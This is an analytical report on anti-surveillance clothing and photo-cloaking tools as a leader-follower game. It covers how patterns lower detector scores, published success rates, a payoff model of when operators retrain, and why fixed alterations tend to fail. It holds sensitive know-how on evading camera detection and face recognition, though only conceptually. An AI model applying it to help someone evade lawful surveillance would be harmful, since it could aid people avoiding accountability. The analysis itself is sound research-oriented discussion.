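# Printed anti-surveillance clothing as a game in which the wearer moves first

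## How printed clothing fools a detector, and what it means to move first

Adversarial clothing carries a printed or knitted pattern, computed in advance to make surveillance software overlook the wearer. Researchers showed in 2020 that a T-shirt could do this, and by 2026 artists and small fashion labels were making similar shirts and knitwear. Much of the disagreement about whether such clothes are useful comes from the fact that the software can change at any time after the pattern is fixed.

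The evader wears the garment to avoid automated detection. The operator, such as a police force or a shopping centre, runs the cameras and chooses the software. A vendor trains the software and ships updates. Most research papers call the wearer the "attacker" and the operator the "defender" because researchers want to know how secure the software is. This report uses "evader" and "operator" because these terms don't imply that either side is in the wrong.

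### From camera image to name

Surveillance software works in stages. A person detector draws a box around every person it finds in each frame of video. A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into a path, so that the figure at the ticket barrier and the figure on the stairs a minute later count as one person. After that, some systems try to identify the person from their face or by matching other footage. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that the detector may also trigger a recording or an alert, so a person it misses may pass without any alarm. But they also warn that a miss in one frame may matter little if the system recovers the person's identity over time. Many night-time systems also use a thermal camera, and a test in visible light gives very little evidence of how clothing would perform against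 one.

The detector gives every box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Whoever sets up the system also sets a threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. Suppose a detector gives a man in a plain shirt 0.85 and the same man in a patterned shirt 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5 his box disappears. At 0.3 it stays, and the shirt has done nothing for him. (A low threshold has its own price, since coat stands and posters start to count as people.)

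A detector learns from a huge number of labelled photographs rather than from a definition of a person, and it ends up responding to visual regularities that tend to go with people. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, Weckert gives as examples the outline of head and shoulders, the proportions of limbs to torso, and the unbroken edge of a body against its background. An adversarial pattern lowers the detector's score by disturbing these regularities. Its designer shows a candidate pattern to a detector, reads the score, and alters the pattern repeatedly until the score collapses. Weckert's account of which features his shirt disturbs is a designer's explanation, not a measurement, but the effect is easy to see. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front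 of a camera with a green box marked "PERSON" around him. The box vanished when he held up the shirt and came back when he took it away.

A pattern made this way targets one particular detector. Weckert designed his to fool YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of open-source detectors, because many camera systems use some version of it. He ultimately wanted to fool the police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, but the police will not say what software those use, and he told Koebler that he cannot promise the shirt works there.

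### Faces are a separate problem

None of this involves facial recognition, though press reports constantly confuse it with person detection. Dezeen ran the headline *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing*, but the Italian label had tested its knitwear on YOLO, which detects objects and does not identify individuals. A syndicated story carried by ABC17 News went further and called YOLO one of the most common algorithms in facial recognition software. People who make the clothes can be more careful. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher with his own clothing line, was a guest on Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* to discuss, among other things, why person detection and facial recognition are different problems.

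A face recognition system follows its own sequence of steps, described in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026). It scans the image for faces, locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and uses them to produce a straight, frontal view. It then reduces that view to a "faceprint", a numerical description of the face's geometry, and compares it with stored ones. The first scan is itself a detector, and it can find a face without a box around the body. The team tested 50 home-made disguises in the lab, and 19 worked. All 19 hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, which a shirt leaves uncovered. The tests used free software from 2021, and the researchers acknowledge that commercial products perform better, so fooling a system today is probably harder.

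NtechLab, a face recognition vendor, told the trade site Biometric Update that its software had found every face in Cap_able's own demonstration video for its knitwear (*Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*). NtechLab has an interest in saying so, but the result is unsurprising because the pattern was tuned to a different kind of software. Hiding the body from a person detector can shield the face only if the operator runs face recognition solely on people the detector has already found.

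### Counting misses

Researchers score these garments mainly with two numbers, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) adopts both as its core measures. The attack success rate is the share of test images in which the detector fails to find the wearer. (The name keeps the older vocabulary of attackers.)

Average precision combines two measures, precision and recall. If a set of images contains ten people and a detector draws eight boxes, six of them on real people, its precision (the share of boxes that are right) is 75% and its recall (the share of people it found) is 60%. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. It is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 for a useless one. Many papers report a "mean average precision"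 over several kinds of object, but *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) notes that when "person" is the only kind, the mean is the same as the average precision for that kind. A pattern that works lowers average precision and raises the attack success rate.

An attack success rate means little without the detector's threshold. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured an attack success rate against YOLO26s, a recent YOLO detector, of 40.7% at a threshold of 0.1 and 67.9% at 0.7. For GDINO-Tiny, which searches for whatever object the user names in text, the rate rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. An operator who suspects evasion could therefore make it harder by lowering the threshold, without buying anything new, but would get more false alarms.

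Both measures can also make a pattern look more effective than it is. A detector's box counts as correct only if it overlaps closely enough with the box marking the person's true position. The usual test divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and the result often has to be at least one half. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes patterns that break one good box into several small ones. Each small box fails the overlap test, so the researcher records a miss, even though a guard watching the screen would see the person covered in boxes.

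### The T-shirt of 2020

Most later work starts from a result by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. Others had already hidden a person from a detector with a pattern on cardboard. Cloth is harder because it creases as the wearer moves. When Xu and colleagues printed the cardboard method's pattern on a shirt, it fooled the detector in only 18% of frames. Their own design accounted for the creasing.

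The designers tested the pattern digitally and on a real shirt. In the digital test, software laid the pattern over the shirt in existing video, and YOLOv2, an early version of YOLO, missed the wearer in 74% of frames. A frame counted only if the detector found the person in ordinary clothes, which excluded frames where it was failing anyway. For the physical test, they printed the shirt and filmed 24 videos on a phone, with the wearer walking among one or two other people. The success rate fell to 57%. It was 64% indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% with new places and people. Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, was harder to fool, with success rates of 61% in the digital test and 47% in the physical one.

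Some of the test conditions favoured the shirt. Its success rate dropped sharply when the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera, because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond seven metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The rate was 32% when the wearer was sitting down. The detection threshold, 0.7, was also fairly strict. That choice was defensible, because both detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal clothing, but a lower threshold would very likely have reduced the 57% success rate.

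Even if the shirt does fool the detector in 57% of frames, the wearer's chance of walking past a camera unseen is much lower. If frames were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.57 to the tenth power, about 0.4%. The true chance is higher because neighbouring frames look alike, so misses come in runs. Still, a tracker needs to detect the wearer in only some of the frames to follow them. The shirt proved that printed cloth could fool a detector, but the result is now mainly of historical interest. YOLOv2 is long out of date, and newer designs have followed. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

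### Leader and follower

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that even a tested design may fail against the next version of the software. He is writing about face recognition, but the concern applies here too. Reuter (2026), in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt*, cites critics who say that vendors quickly train their systems on evasion patterns. Weckert plans to release a new pattern with each new version of YOLO. All three describe a sequence of moves, for which game theory has a standard model.

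In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first. The other, the follower, sees that move and then responds. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the situation in 1934 for two firms selling the same product, one of which sets its output before the other. The follower picks its best response, the move that serves it best given what the leader has done. Backward induction solves the game by starting with the last move. It finds the follower's best response to each move the leader could make, then selects the move that leaves the leader best off after that response.

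In Stackelberg's model, the firm that moves first gains by producing a lot, which lowers the price, so its rival does best to produce less. This works only if the first firm is committed to its decision. If it could quietly cut its output later, the rival would have no reason to produce less. A printed garment is a commitment in the same sense, because the wearer can leave it at home but cannot alter it.

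Here, though, commitment doesn't help the leader. Two firms both suffer from a glut, so the follower has a reason to produce less. An operator who wants to find people has no similar reason to hold back, because whatever helps the evader hide is a loss to the operator. When one player's gain is the other's loss, revealing a fixed move can only help the opponent.

The evader is the leader if we treat the game as starting when the shirt is printed. In the earlier design round, Weckert was the one responding, because he designed his shirt against a version of YOLO that already existed.

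### Two patterns, two detectors

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on what the follower can see. The evader owns two shirts, with patterns A and B. The operator can run one of two detectors, each of which defeats one pattern.

| | Operator runs detector 1 | Operator runs detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evader wears pattern A | found | missed |
| Evader wears pattern B | missed | found |

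If the evader commits to one shirt and the operator knows which, backward induction shows that the operator always finds her. The operator's best response is detector 1 if she wears shirt A and detector 2 if she wears shirt B, so it makes no difference which she picks. If the operator must instead commit to a detector first and she knows which, she escapes every time, even though the shirts and detectors are the same.

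A player who settles on one move is using a pure strategy, while a player who chooses among moves at random, with fixed probabilities, is using a mixed strategy. Suppose the evader wears A with probability *p* and B otherwise, and the operator has to choose a detector before learning which shirt she has on. Detector 1 misses her whenever she wears B, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. Detector 2 misses her with probability *p*. An operator who knows *p* will run whichever detector misses her less often, so her chance of escape is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. If she wears A 70% of the time, the operator runs detector 1 and misses her 30% of the time. Her best choice is *p* = ½, because then either detector misses her half the time. She can even announce that she picks her shirt by tossing a coin, since knowing the odds doesn't help the operator.

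Real patterns are less reliable than the ones in the table. If the undefeated shirt worked in 57% of frames, as the 2020 T-shirt did, and the defeated one worked in none, choosing between them by coin toss would work in 28.5% of frames on average.

The coin toss protects her only if the operator doesn't learn the result. An operator who sees the day's shirt before choosing a detector is back in the first version of the game and finds her every time, even if the coin is fair. The toss also doesn't help against an operator who runs both detectors on the same footage and accepts a box from either. Running both would take more computing and produce more false alarms, but the table leaves out these and all other drawbacks.

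## A model of one garment and one decision to retrain

In the two-shirt example, the operator had a working detector for each pattern and could switch between them for free. In practice, the operator has to pay to retrain a detector, and the wearer has to pay for the shirt. With these costs included, one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss, and an operator who knows how to defeat a pattern may still do better to ignore it.

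The model below shows when that happens. It is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are round figures with no data behind them. (Evidence on real prices and retraining costs comes later.)

### Moves and payoffs

People first decide whether to buy a garment with a particular pattern. The operator then sees the pattern in use and decides whether to pay for targeted retraining, which means training the detector on examples of the pattern until it detects people wearing it. The retrained detector takes time to reach the cameras. The response delay is the number of outings from the garment's first use until a detector that defeats it is running.

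| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | price of the garment | 300 |
| *w* | cost to the wearer of each outing in it | 2 |
| *v* | gain to the wearer from each outing on which the system misses her | 10 |
| *T* | number of outings the garment lasts | 100 |
| *p*₀ | added chance of a miss on each outing, before retraining | 0.6 |
| *p*₁ | added chance of a miss on each outing, after retraining | 0.1 |
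| *L* | operator's loss from each missed outing | 5 |
| *n* | number of people wearing the same design | varies |
| *K* | cost of retraining | 50,000 |
| *d* | response delay, in outings | 30 |

All costs and gains are measured in the same currency. The cost *w* covers discomfort and the stares of passers-by, and *v* is what the wearer would pay to go undetected once.

Detectors sometimes miss people in plain clothes too, so *p*₀ and *p*₁ count only the chance that the shirt adds. If the cameras miss 5% of people in plain clothes and 65% of people in the shirt, *p*₀ is 0.6. Both chances also refer to whole outings rather than single frames, so they may be far lower than a shirt's attack success rate, and the example's 0.6 is generous to the wearer.

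### When the operator retrains

Backward induction starts with the operator, who moves last. If it does nothing, the garments cost it *n* · *L* · *p*₀ · *T* over their lifetime. If it retrains, the wearers keep the higher chance of a miss for *d* outings and have the lower one for the remaining *T* − *d*, and the operator also pays for the work. Its total cost is then

*n* · *L* · (*p*₀ · *d* + *p*₁ · (*T* − *d*)) + *K*

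The losses during the delay are the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. The operator does better to retrain if

*n* · *L* · (*p*₀ − *p*₁) · (*T* − *d*) > *K*

In the example, retraining saves the operator 5 × 0.5 × 70 = 175 per wearer. The total saving is 49,875 with 285 wearers, slightly less than retraining costs, and 50,050 with 286, so the operator retrains only if there are at least 286 wearers.

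The threshold rises with the cost of retraining. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) reports the same relationship in a game about computer intrusions, where the defender can wipe and reinstall a machine that an attacker may have compromised. The more reinstalling costs, the surer the defender has to be that the machine is compromised before reinstalling is worthwhile. When reinstalling costs very little, the attacker never starts probing.

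The operator's rule assumes that people keep wearing the shirt after the retraining. In the example they would stop, because a 10% chance of gaining 10 doesn't make up for losing 2. An operator that foresaw this would expect retraining to avoid 0.6 misses per outing instead of 0.5, and would retrain once there were 239 wearers. But it would have to know what wearers gain and lose by wearing the shirt. All the figures below use the simpler rule, which needs only quantities the operator can estimate from its own side.

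### When the garment pays

The evader has to decide whether to buy while expecting the operator to follow that rule. If it never retrains, she gains *v* · *p*₀ − *w* on an average outing, and over the life of the garment her payoff is

*T* · (*v* · *p*₀ − *w*) − *F*

With the example's numbers she gains 4 per outing, or 400 in all, and is 100 ahead after paying for the shirt.

If the operator does retrain, her payoff is

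*d* · (*v* · *p*₀ − *w*) + max(0, (*T* − *d*) · (*v* · *p*₁ − *w*)) − *F*

The "max" is there because she can stop wearing the shirt once it is no longer worth wearing, so the later outings can't make her worse off. In the example, she gains 4 on each of the first 30 outings and then stops. She gains 120 in total from a shirt that cost 300, so she loses 180.

Someone with more at stake might keep wearing the garment after the operator retrains. A person who values each missed outing at 30 gains 16 per outing before the retraining and 1 per outing afterwards, and ends up 250 ahead overall.

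### Hopeless, temporary and stable positions

The two payoffs and the operator's rule together determine which of three positions the wearer is in.

| | Operator does not retrain | Operator retrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Wearer comes out ahead** | stable | temporary |
| **Wearer does not come out ahead** | hopeless | hopeless |

A position is hopeless if the garment would not be worth buying even if the operator ignored it, or if the response the wearer should expect from the operator would turn her gain into a loss. A wearer who can work this out doesn't buy the garment, so the operator never has to retrain. In a temporary position, the operator does retrain, but the wearer has already gained enough to come out ahead. In a stable position, the garment is worth buying, and retraining would cost the operator more than it saved.

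The example is stable with 285 wearers, each of whom gains 100, but hopeless with 286, even though the shirt and the detector are the same.

The response delay affects both sides' calculations. At 4 per outing, a wearer needs 75 outings to earn back the price of the shirt, so with a delay of 75 outings she breaks even despite the retraining. The new detector is then useful to the operator for only the remaining 25 outings. Retraining saves it 62.5 per wearer instead of 175, so the threshold at which it breaks even rises to 800 wearers. With a delay of 80, the threshold is 1,000. If 1,200 people wore the shirt, the operator would retrain and each wearer would still gain 20, though this situation would be temporary. With a delay of 100 or more, the shirts have worn out by the time the new detector arrives, so no number of wearers could justify retraining.

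A more effective pattern can leave its wearers worse off. If *p*₀ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, a wearer gains 6 per outing and would gain 300 in total if the operator never retrained. But the stronger pattern does the operator more harm, so the operator retrains once 205 people wear it. If 250 people wear the same design, each gains 100 with the weaker pattern but loses 120 with the stronger one.

Kantarcioglu and Xi's *Adversarial Data Mining* describes a similar reversal on the defender's side. It compares three measurements that a filter could use to tell harmful items from harmless ones. The adversary could disguise the measurement that separated the two groups best at the start without any loss. After both sides had adapted, that measurement had an error rate of 23%, the highest of the three. Another measurement, which was less accurate at first but which the adversary could disguise only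 at a loss, had an error rate of 13%.

### What each buyer does to the others

The 286th purchase turns a total gain of 28,500 into a total loss of 51,480, because 285 buyers would each gain 100 but 286 buyers each lose 180. The 286th buyer is one of the losers, so if everyone could see how many shirts had sold, sales would stop at 285.

Buyers generally can't see this, so they have to guess the chance *q* that the operator will retrain. A buyer's expected payoff is 100 · (1 − *q*) − 180 · *q*, which is positive only if *q* is below about 36%. People who value a missed outing at 30 gain whether or not the operator retrains, so they have no reason to stop buying at 285, and their purchases can ruin the shirt for everyone who values it less.

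*A Stackelberg Game Perspective on the Conflict Between Machine Learning and Data* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2016) models internet users who add noise to their data to frustrate a tracker. One user's noise makes the tracker's predictions less accurate for all of them, but the best amount for her to add doesn't depend on how much the others add. By contrast, a wearer's best choice depends on how many others wear the garment, because the operator responds to that number. Pawlick and Zhu also found that if adding noise brings a fixed loss, whatever the amount, it discourages users from adding any, even where some would otherwise be worthwhile. The price of a shirt similarly discourages people who go out only occasionally from buying one.

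That price is itself likely to depend on how many people share a design. Suppose computing and testing a pattern costs 20,000, printing each shirt costs 100, and the buyers split the design cost equally. The price is then 100 + 20,000/*n*. With the other numbers unchanged, the outcome switches several times as *n* grows:

| Wearers | Price of a shirt | Operator retrains? | Payoff per wearer | Position |
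|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | no | −100 | hopeless |
| 100 | 300 | no | 100 | stable |
| 285 | 170 | no | 230 | stable |
| 286 | 170 | yes | −50 | hopeless |
| 2,000 | 110 | yes | 10 | temporary |

A group of fewer than 67 wearers can't cover the cost of the design. A group of 67 to 285 is stable, and each new member makes the shirt cheaper for the rest. Above 285, the operator retrains and every wearer loses, unless the design has more than 1,000 buyers and is so cheap that it pays for itself within 30 outings. Even then, a wearer's gain is always below 20, far less than in a group of 285.

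Wearers could therefore do better by splitting up among several designs. If 1,000 people all wear one pattern, the operator retrains and they only break even. If they divide into four groups of 250, each with its own pattern, no group reaches the threshold and each person gains 220. This works only if the operator has to retrain separately for each pattern. If it could cover all four by retraining once, for 50,000, it would weigh that cost against all 1,000 wearers and would retrain.

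Operators can share costs too. A vendor that trains a detector for many customers pays for the retraining once and ships the result to all of them. Suppose it has 100 customers, each with three wearers on its cameras. Retraining would save each customer 525, so none of them would pay 50,000 for it alone, but a one-hundredth share costs only 500. The decision to retrain then depends on the total number of wearers across all the vendor's customers, which is 300 here, so a design can prompt retraining even if each customer sees only a few wearers. The vendor also needs to profit from the work, by charging for it or by keeping customers who might otherwise leave.

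### A threat the operator would not carry out

An operator facing 200 wearers loses 60,000 over the life of the shirts. Retraining would cost 50,000 and save only 35,000, so the operator does not retrain. If it could persuade people in advance that it would retrain against any new pattern within 30 outings, nobody who values a missed outing at 10 would buy the shirt, and the operator would lose nothing.

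People have no reason to believe this threat. Once 200 of them are wearing the shirt, carrying it out would leave the operator 15,000 worse off than doing nothing. Backward induction rules out such threats because it assumes that each player does what is best for itself at the time. Kantarcioglu and Xi mention an extension of their own game in which the defender can accept a loss to punish the adversary, but this deters no one until the defender is known for doing it.

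The operator could make its threat to retrain believable by signing a contract that obliges its vendor to retrain against every new pattern. It would then be committed before anyone bought a shirt, which would make it the leader.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a defender who commits first in this way, against attacks on AI systems such as assistants that read a user's documents. The defender decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses before an attacker does, and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker sees these decisions and chooses how hard to search. Faster repair makes an attack less profitable because the attacker has less time to exploit the weakness, just as a shorter response delay hurts the wearer.

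Majumdar and Chavan show that the attacker gives up once the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a certain level. That level is higher when attacks are more valuable or searching is more productive, and lower when searching costs more. Faster repair can therefore make up for slower discovery. They also show that the defender may not want to deter every attack, because the necessary spending can exceed the damage it prevents. An operator considering a retraining contract would face the same choice, since the contract may cost more than the missed detections would if few people are likely to wear such shirts.

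### Who leads in published models

The formal precedent for this kind of game is a model of spam filtering in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011). The learner, which trains the filter, moves first. The spammer sees the filter and rewrites messages to get past it, incurring a penalty that grows with the extent of the changes. The learner anticipates this response and chooses the filter that will do best after the rewriting. In one test, the spammer in the model added about 15 words to each message and deleted about 18 when the penalty was low, but added and deleted only about one each when it was high.

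Brückner and Scheffer also trained filters on old emails and tested them on later ones from four collections. On three of these, the filters that anticipated the spammer's response beat standard ones. On the fourth, which covered only a few months, they had no significant advantage, probably because the spam had hardly changed.

They considered having the adversary move first, but thought this contradicted the intuition behind an adversarial problem, because the learner would know how the data was going to change and would have only "a simple optimization problem" to solve. Moving first is natural for the wearer of printed clothing, however. A spammer can rewrite a message in minutes, but a wearer can't change the pattern printed on her shirt, and *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the side that updates more slowly becomes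 the leader. The operator can see the pattern before responding, so it only has to decide whether defeating it is worth the money.

The learner still leads in recent work such as *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), but not every paper follows this convention. Kantarcioglu and Xi let the adversary lead and contrast their approach with Brückner and Scheffer's. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) describes the adversary as the usual leader in adversarial training, where a developer trains a system on examples meant to fool it. In the image-recognition game in *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the adversary alters images and the classifier follows by retraining. This is close to the garment game, except that the adversary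 revises the alterations after every retraining.

A user who wants privacy can do well as leader if they commit to a random rule. Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2012), in *Protecting Location Privacy*, studied phone users who want local information without revealing exactly where they are. The phone sends a false location drawn at random according to a rule. The tracker knows the rule and makes its best guess, but it never sees the true location, so the user keeps some privacy. The coin toss between two shirts worked the same way as long as the operator didn't learn the result, but a single printed pattern involves no random draw to hide.

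Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017), in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, derived a similar guarantee for people who alter their photos before posting them online. The user chooses at random among alterations and the recogniser chooses among countermeasures such as blurring, neither knowing what the other has picked. Choosing with the right probabilities guarantees the user a minimum rate of misrecognition whatever the recogniser does. But this holds only while the recognition software stays the same. Oh and colleagues left open what happens when the recogniser retrains, and retraining is the operator's only move in the garment game.

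### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone buys on the same day, but in practice sales are spread out, and late buyers fare worse. Someone who buys the example's shirt 20 outings after its first use gets only 10 good outings before the retrained detector arrives, and loses 260 instead of 180. The operator may also be slow to notice the pattern, and it has to estimate the number of wearers from people its system fails to detect.

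In the model, the operator can respond only by retraining, but a real operator could instead lower the detector's confidence threshold. Retraining might also make the detector worse at finding people in ordinary clothes, and the single payment *K* doesn't include that continuing loss.

Even a stable position can end without any decision about the shirt. The vendor may ship a new detector for other reasons, and that detector may happen to defeat the pattern, regardless of how many people wear it. A designer can also restart the game by making a new pattern against the retrained detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* describes several such rounds. In its simplest experiment, patterns designed against retrained detectors degraded detection more, on average across all the detectors tested, than first-round patterns did.

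The model also assumes that the wearer keeps the benefit of every outing on which the detector misses her. If the operator stores its footage, it can run the retrained detector over the old recordings, and she may lose the benefit of the 30 outings on which the shirt worked.

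## The case that a fixed garment loses

The strongest argument against moving first comes from research on photographs. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied people who alter their photos before posting them, so that companies that copy photos from the web can't use them to recognise the person later. They conclude that this protection cannot last. A company can keep its copy of a photo and the person can't change that copy, so the alteration has to defeat every recogniser that anyone will ever build from it. Recognising a face is a different task from detecting a person, but someone who wears a printed garment also moves first.

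### How altering a photo is meant to work

A face recogniser typically compares the faceprint of a new picture with a store of named faceprints and returns the name attached to the closest one. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a free program, also called Fawkes, designed to corrupt that store. The program makes changes to a photo that people can hardly see but that push its faceprint towards another person's. If a woman posts only altered photos, the store holds a misleading faceprint under her name, and an ordinary picture of her from a street camera doesn't match it. Researchers call this data poisoning because it spoils the material a model learns from. A patterned shirt instead changes what the camera records and leaves the stored faceprints alone.

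Shan and colleagues reported that recognisers failed to identify Fawkes users at least 95% of the time, and every time in tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. But *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival tool, found Fawkes ineffective in every experiment. Different set-ups probably explain part of the disagreement. According to *SoK* (2021), a survey of such tools, Fawkes assumes a recogniser that learns a category for each person, whereas LowKey assumes one that looks up the nearest stored faceprints.

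### A game in rounds

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues first describe the standard form of the contest, a single exchange. The user alters her photos, the trainer builds a model from them, and the model then receives an unaltered picture of her. She wins if the model misidentifies her and the altered photos still look like the originals.

They argue that this is the wrong game, because people keep posting photos and trainers keep collecting them. Their version has many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos and the trainer adds them to all the old ones. Both can change their methods between rounds, but only the trainer can apply a new method to old photos.

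Suppose that in round ten the trainer finds a method that defeats every alteration used so far. It can build its recogniser from the photos of the first nine rounds and ignore anything newer until it can defeat that too. A cleverer alteration in round eleven doesn't help the user, because the trainer doesn't need those photos. Her face changes too slowly to help, since a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that this is an arms race, because the trainer has to succeed only once and the user can't update the alterations in photos she has already posted.

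The trainer also knows more than the user. If a tool is public, the trainer can run any number of photos through it. The user never sees the trainer's model and can't find out whether her photos fooled it.

### Training on the tool's own output

An adaptive trainer, in the paper's terms, uses this access to run photos labelled with people's names through the tool. It then trains the recogniser to produce similar faceprints for the altered and unaltered versions of a face. If this works, the recogniser will also recognise altered photos of people who were not in its training data.

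Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the idea on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's photos as posted online and kept the rest as new pictures to identify. In each run, one celebrity played the user and altered all of their own posted photos, while the other 529 altered none. They repeated each experiment 20 times, with a different celebrity as the user each time, and averaged the results.

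A recogniser with no special training misidentified protected users in 55–77% of new pictures, depending on the tool, and unprotected users in only 8%. After it was trained on altered photos of 265 other celebrities, its error rate for protected users fell to the ordinary level. The result also held on a second collection, with 150 celebrities, that was not used in the training.

A trainer can also detect and discard altered photos. A model trained on photos of 25 people detected altered photos of 20 others with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall. When trained only on Fawkes photos, it still detected 99.8% of LowKey's, but a model trained on LowKey photos detected only 44% of those from Fawkes. Filtering helps the trainer because a single unaltered photo of the user is enough to break the protection, and a friend may well have posted one.

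Training against a fixed alteration is much easier than the usual task of making a model robust. In adversarial training, a developer alters images to fool the model, updates the model, and then has to alter the images again because the updated model has different weaknesses. The alteration in a posted photo doesn't change, so the developer can treat it like any other variation in how faces look, such as glasses or bad lighting. A printed pattern may be easier still in one respect, since a shirt carries the same design on every wearer while Fawkes computes a different alteration for each photo. But it may also be harder, because cloth creases and turns away from the camera. The artist Adam Harvey, quoted in HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021), thinks attacks of this kind mostly strengthen the networks they target.

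A tool could in principle resist the adaptive trainer by altering each user's photos using a secret random rule, so that one user's photos reveal nothing useful about another's. No existing tool did this, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call it an open problem. Dividing wearers among several printed designs has a similar aim, but anyone who sees a design can copy it.

### Waiting for a better model

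A trainer can also win without knowing that the tools exist. This "oblivious" trainer keeps the photos, waits for someone to develop a better recogniser for other reasons, and then runs it on them. The equivalent for a camera operator is a software upgrade that wasn't designed to defeat the clothing.

The first public version of Fawkes, from July 2020, fooled only the recogniser it was designed against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, fooled its own target every time and also worked against several other well-known recognisers. It failed against MagFace, a newer recogniser, and against one that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made by adapting CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI. LowKey did better and fooled MagFace, but the adapted CLIP misidentified LowKey users in only 16% of pictures, compared with about 8% for everyone else.

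The dates only partly fit the researchers' account of waiting for a newer model. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The results most directly show that an alteration can fail on a model its designers did not plan for, whether or not that model is newer.

A separate experiment isolates the effect of time better. The researchers altered ordinary images of objects to fool four well-known models available in 2015, then showed them to 14 models published between December 2015 and October 2020. These are five of the results:

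| Model | Published | Correct on normal images | Correct on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The alterations clearly became less effective over five years, but not steadily. One of the 2019 models was about as easy to fool as one from 2017, and even the best model in 2020 did 26 points worse on altered images than on normal ones. Someone training models over decades can tolerate this uneven progress, but a camera operator whose targets wear the shirt for one summer may get an upgrade that makes no difference.

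A robust model can also be less accurate on unaltered pictures. The adapted CLIP recognised 92% of them and MagFace 96.6%, so a trainer with few protected users might not want to switch. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss by running MagFace first and using the robust model only if MagFace found no close match. They set the cut-off so that fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures went through both models, and the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

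### What happened to the tools

Fawkes and LowKey are now of historical interest. Fawkes had its last update in May 2022, by which time people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026).

In early 2021, altering photos with Fawkes suddenly stopped working against Microsoft's Azure service. BGR reports that Fawkes's developers saw evidence of training against their tool, but NDTV quotes one of them, Emily Wenger, as saying "We don't know what happened." Outsiders can't easily tell targeted retraining from an upgrade that defeats a tool by accident, and the effect on the user is the same.

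The developers updated Fawkes until it fooled Azure again, and Wenger called the contest a "cat-and-mouse arms race". That description fits new photos well enough, but not old ones, which keep their earlier alterations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a user who had altered half her photos with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0, using the recogniser that version 1.0 was built to fool. Version 1.0 fooled it every time when applied to all her photos, but with half still in the older version, the recogniser's error rate was 6%.

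Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, ran photos altered by Fawkes and two other tools through Amazon's and Face++'s commercial face recognition services. Most of the photos still matched the original person, and every result they report for four further tools on Face++ was also a match. They attribute this to updates to the services since the tools came out. That is plausible, but they compared their results with those in the original papers instead of running the same photos through old and new versions of the services, so differences in testing may explain some of the decline.

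Differences in testing affect the measured success of altered photos. Deployed recognisers straighten and crop the face before computing a faceprint. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that most published evaluations skip these steps. Including them cut a standard method's success rate from 54.8% to 24.3% on the same photos and recognisers. Their own earlier method fell only from 92.9% to 86%. Redesigning alterations to allow for the extra steps raised success by 24 to 58 points on a commercial system and on three modern recognisers that had not been used in the design. So in 2026 a careful first mover can still beat recognisers it hasn't seen, and the case against altered photos depends on how long such a success lasts.

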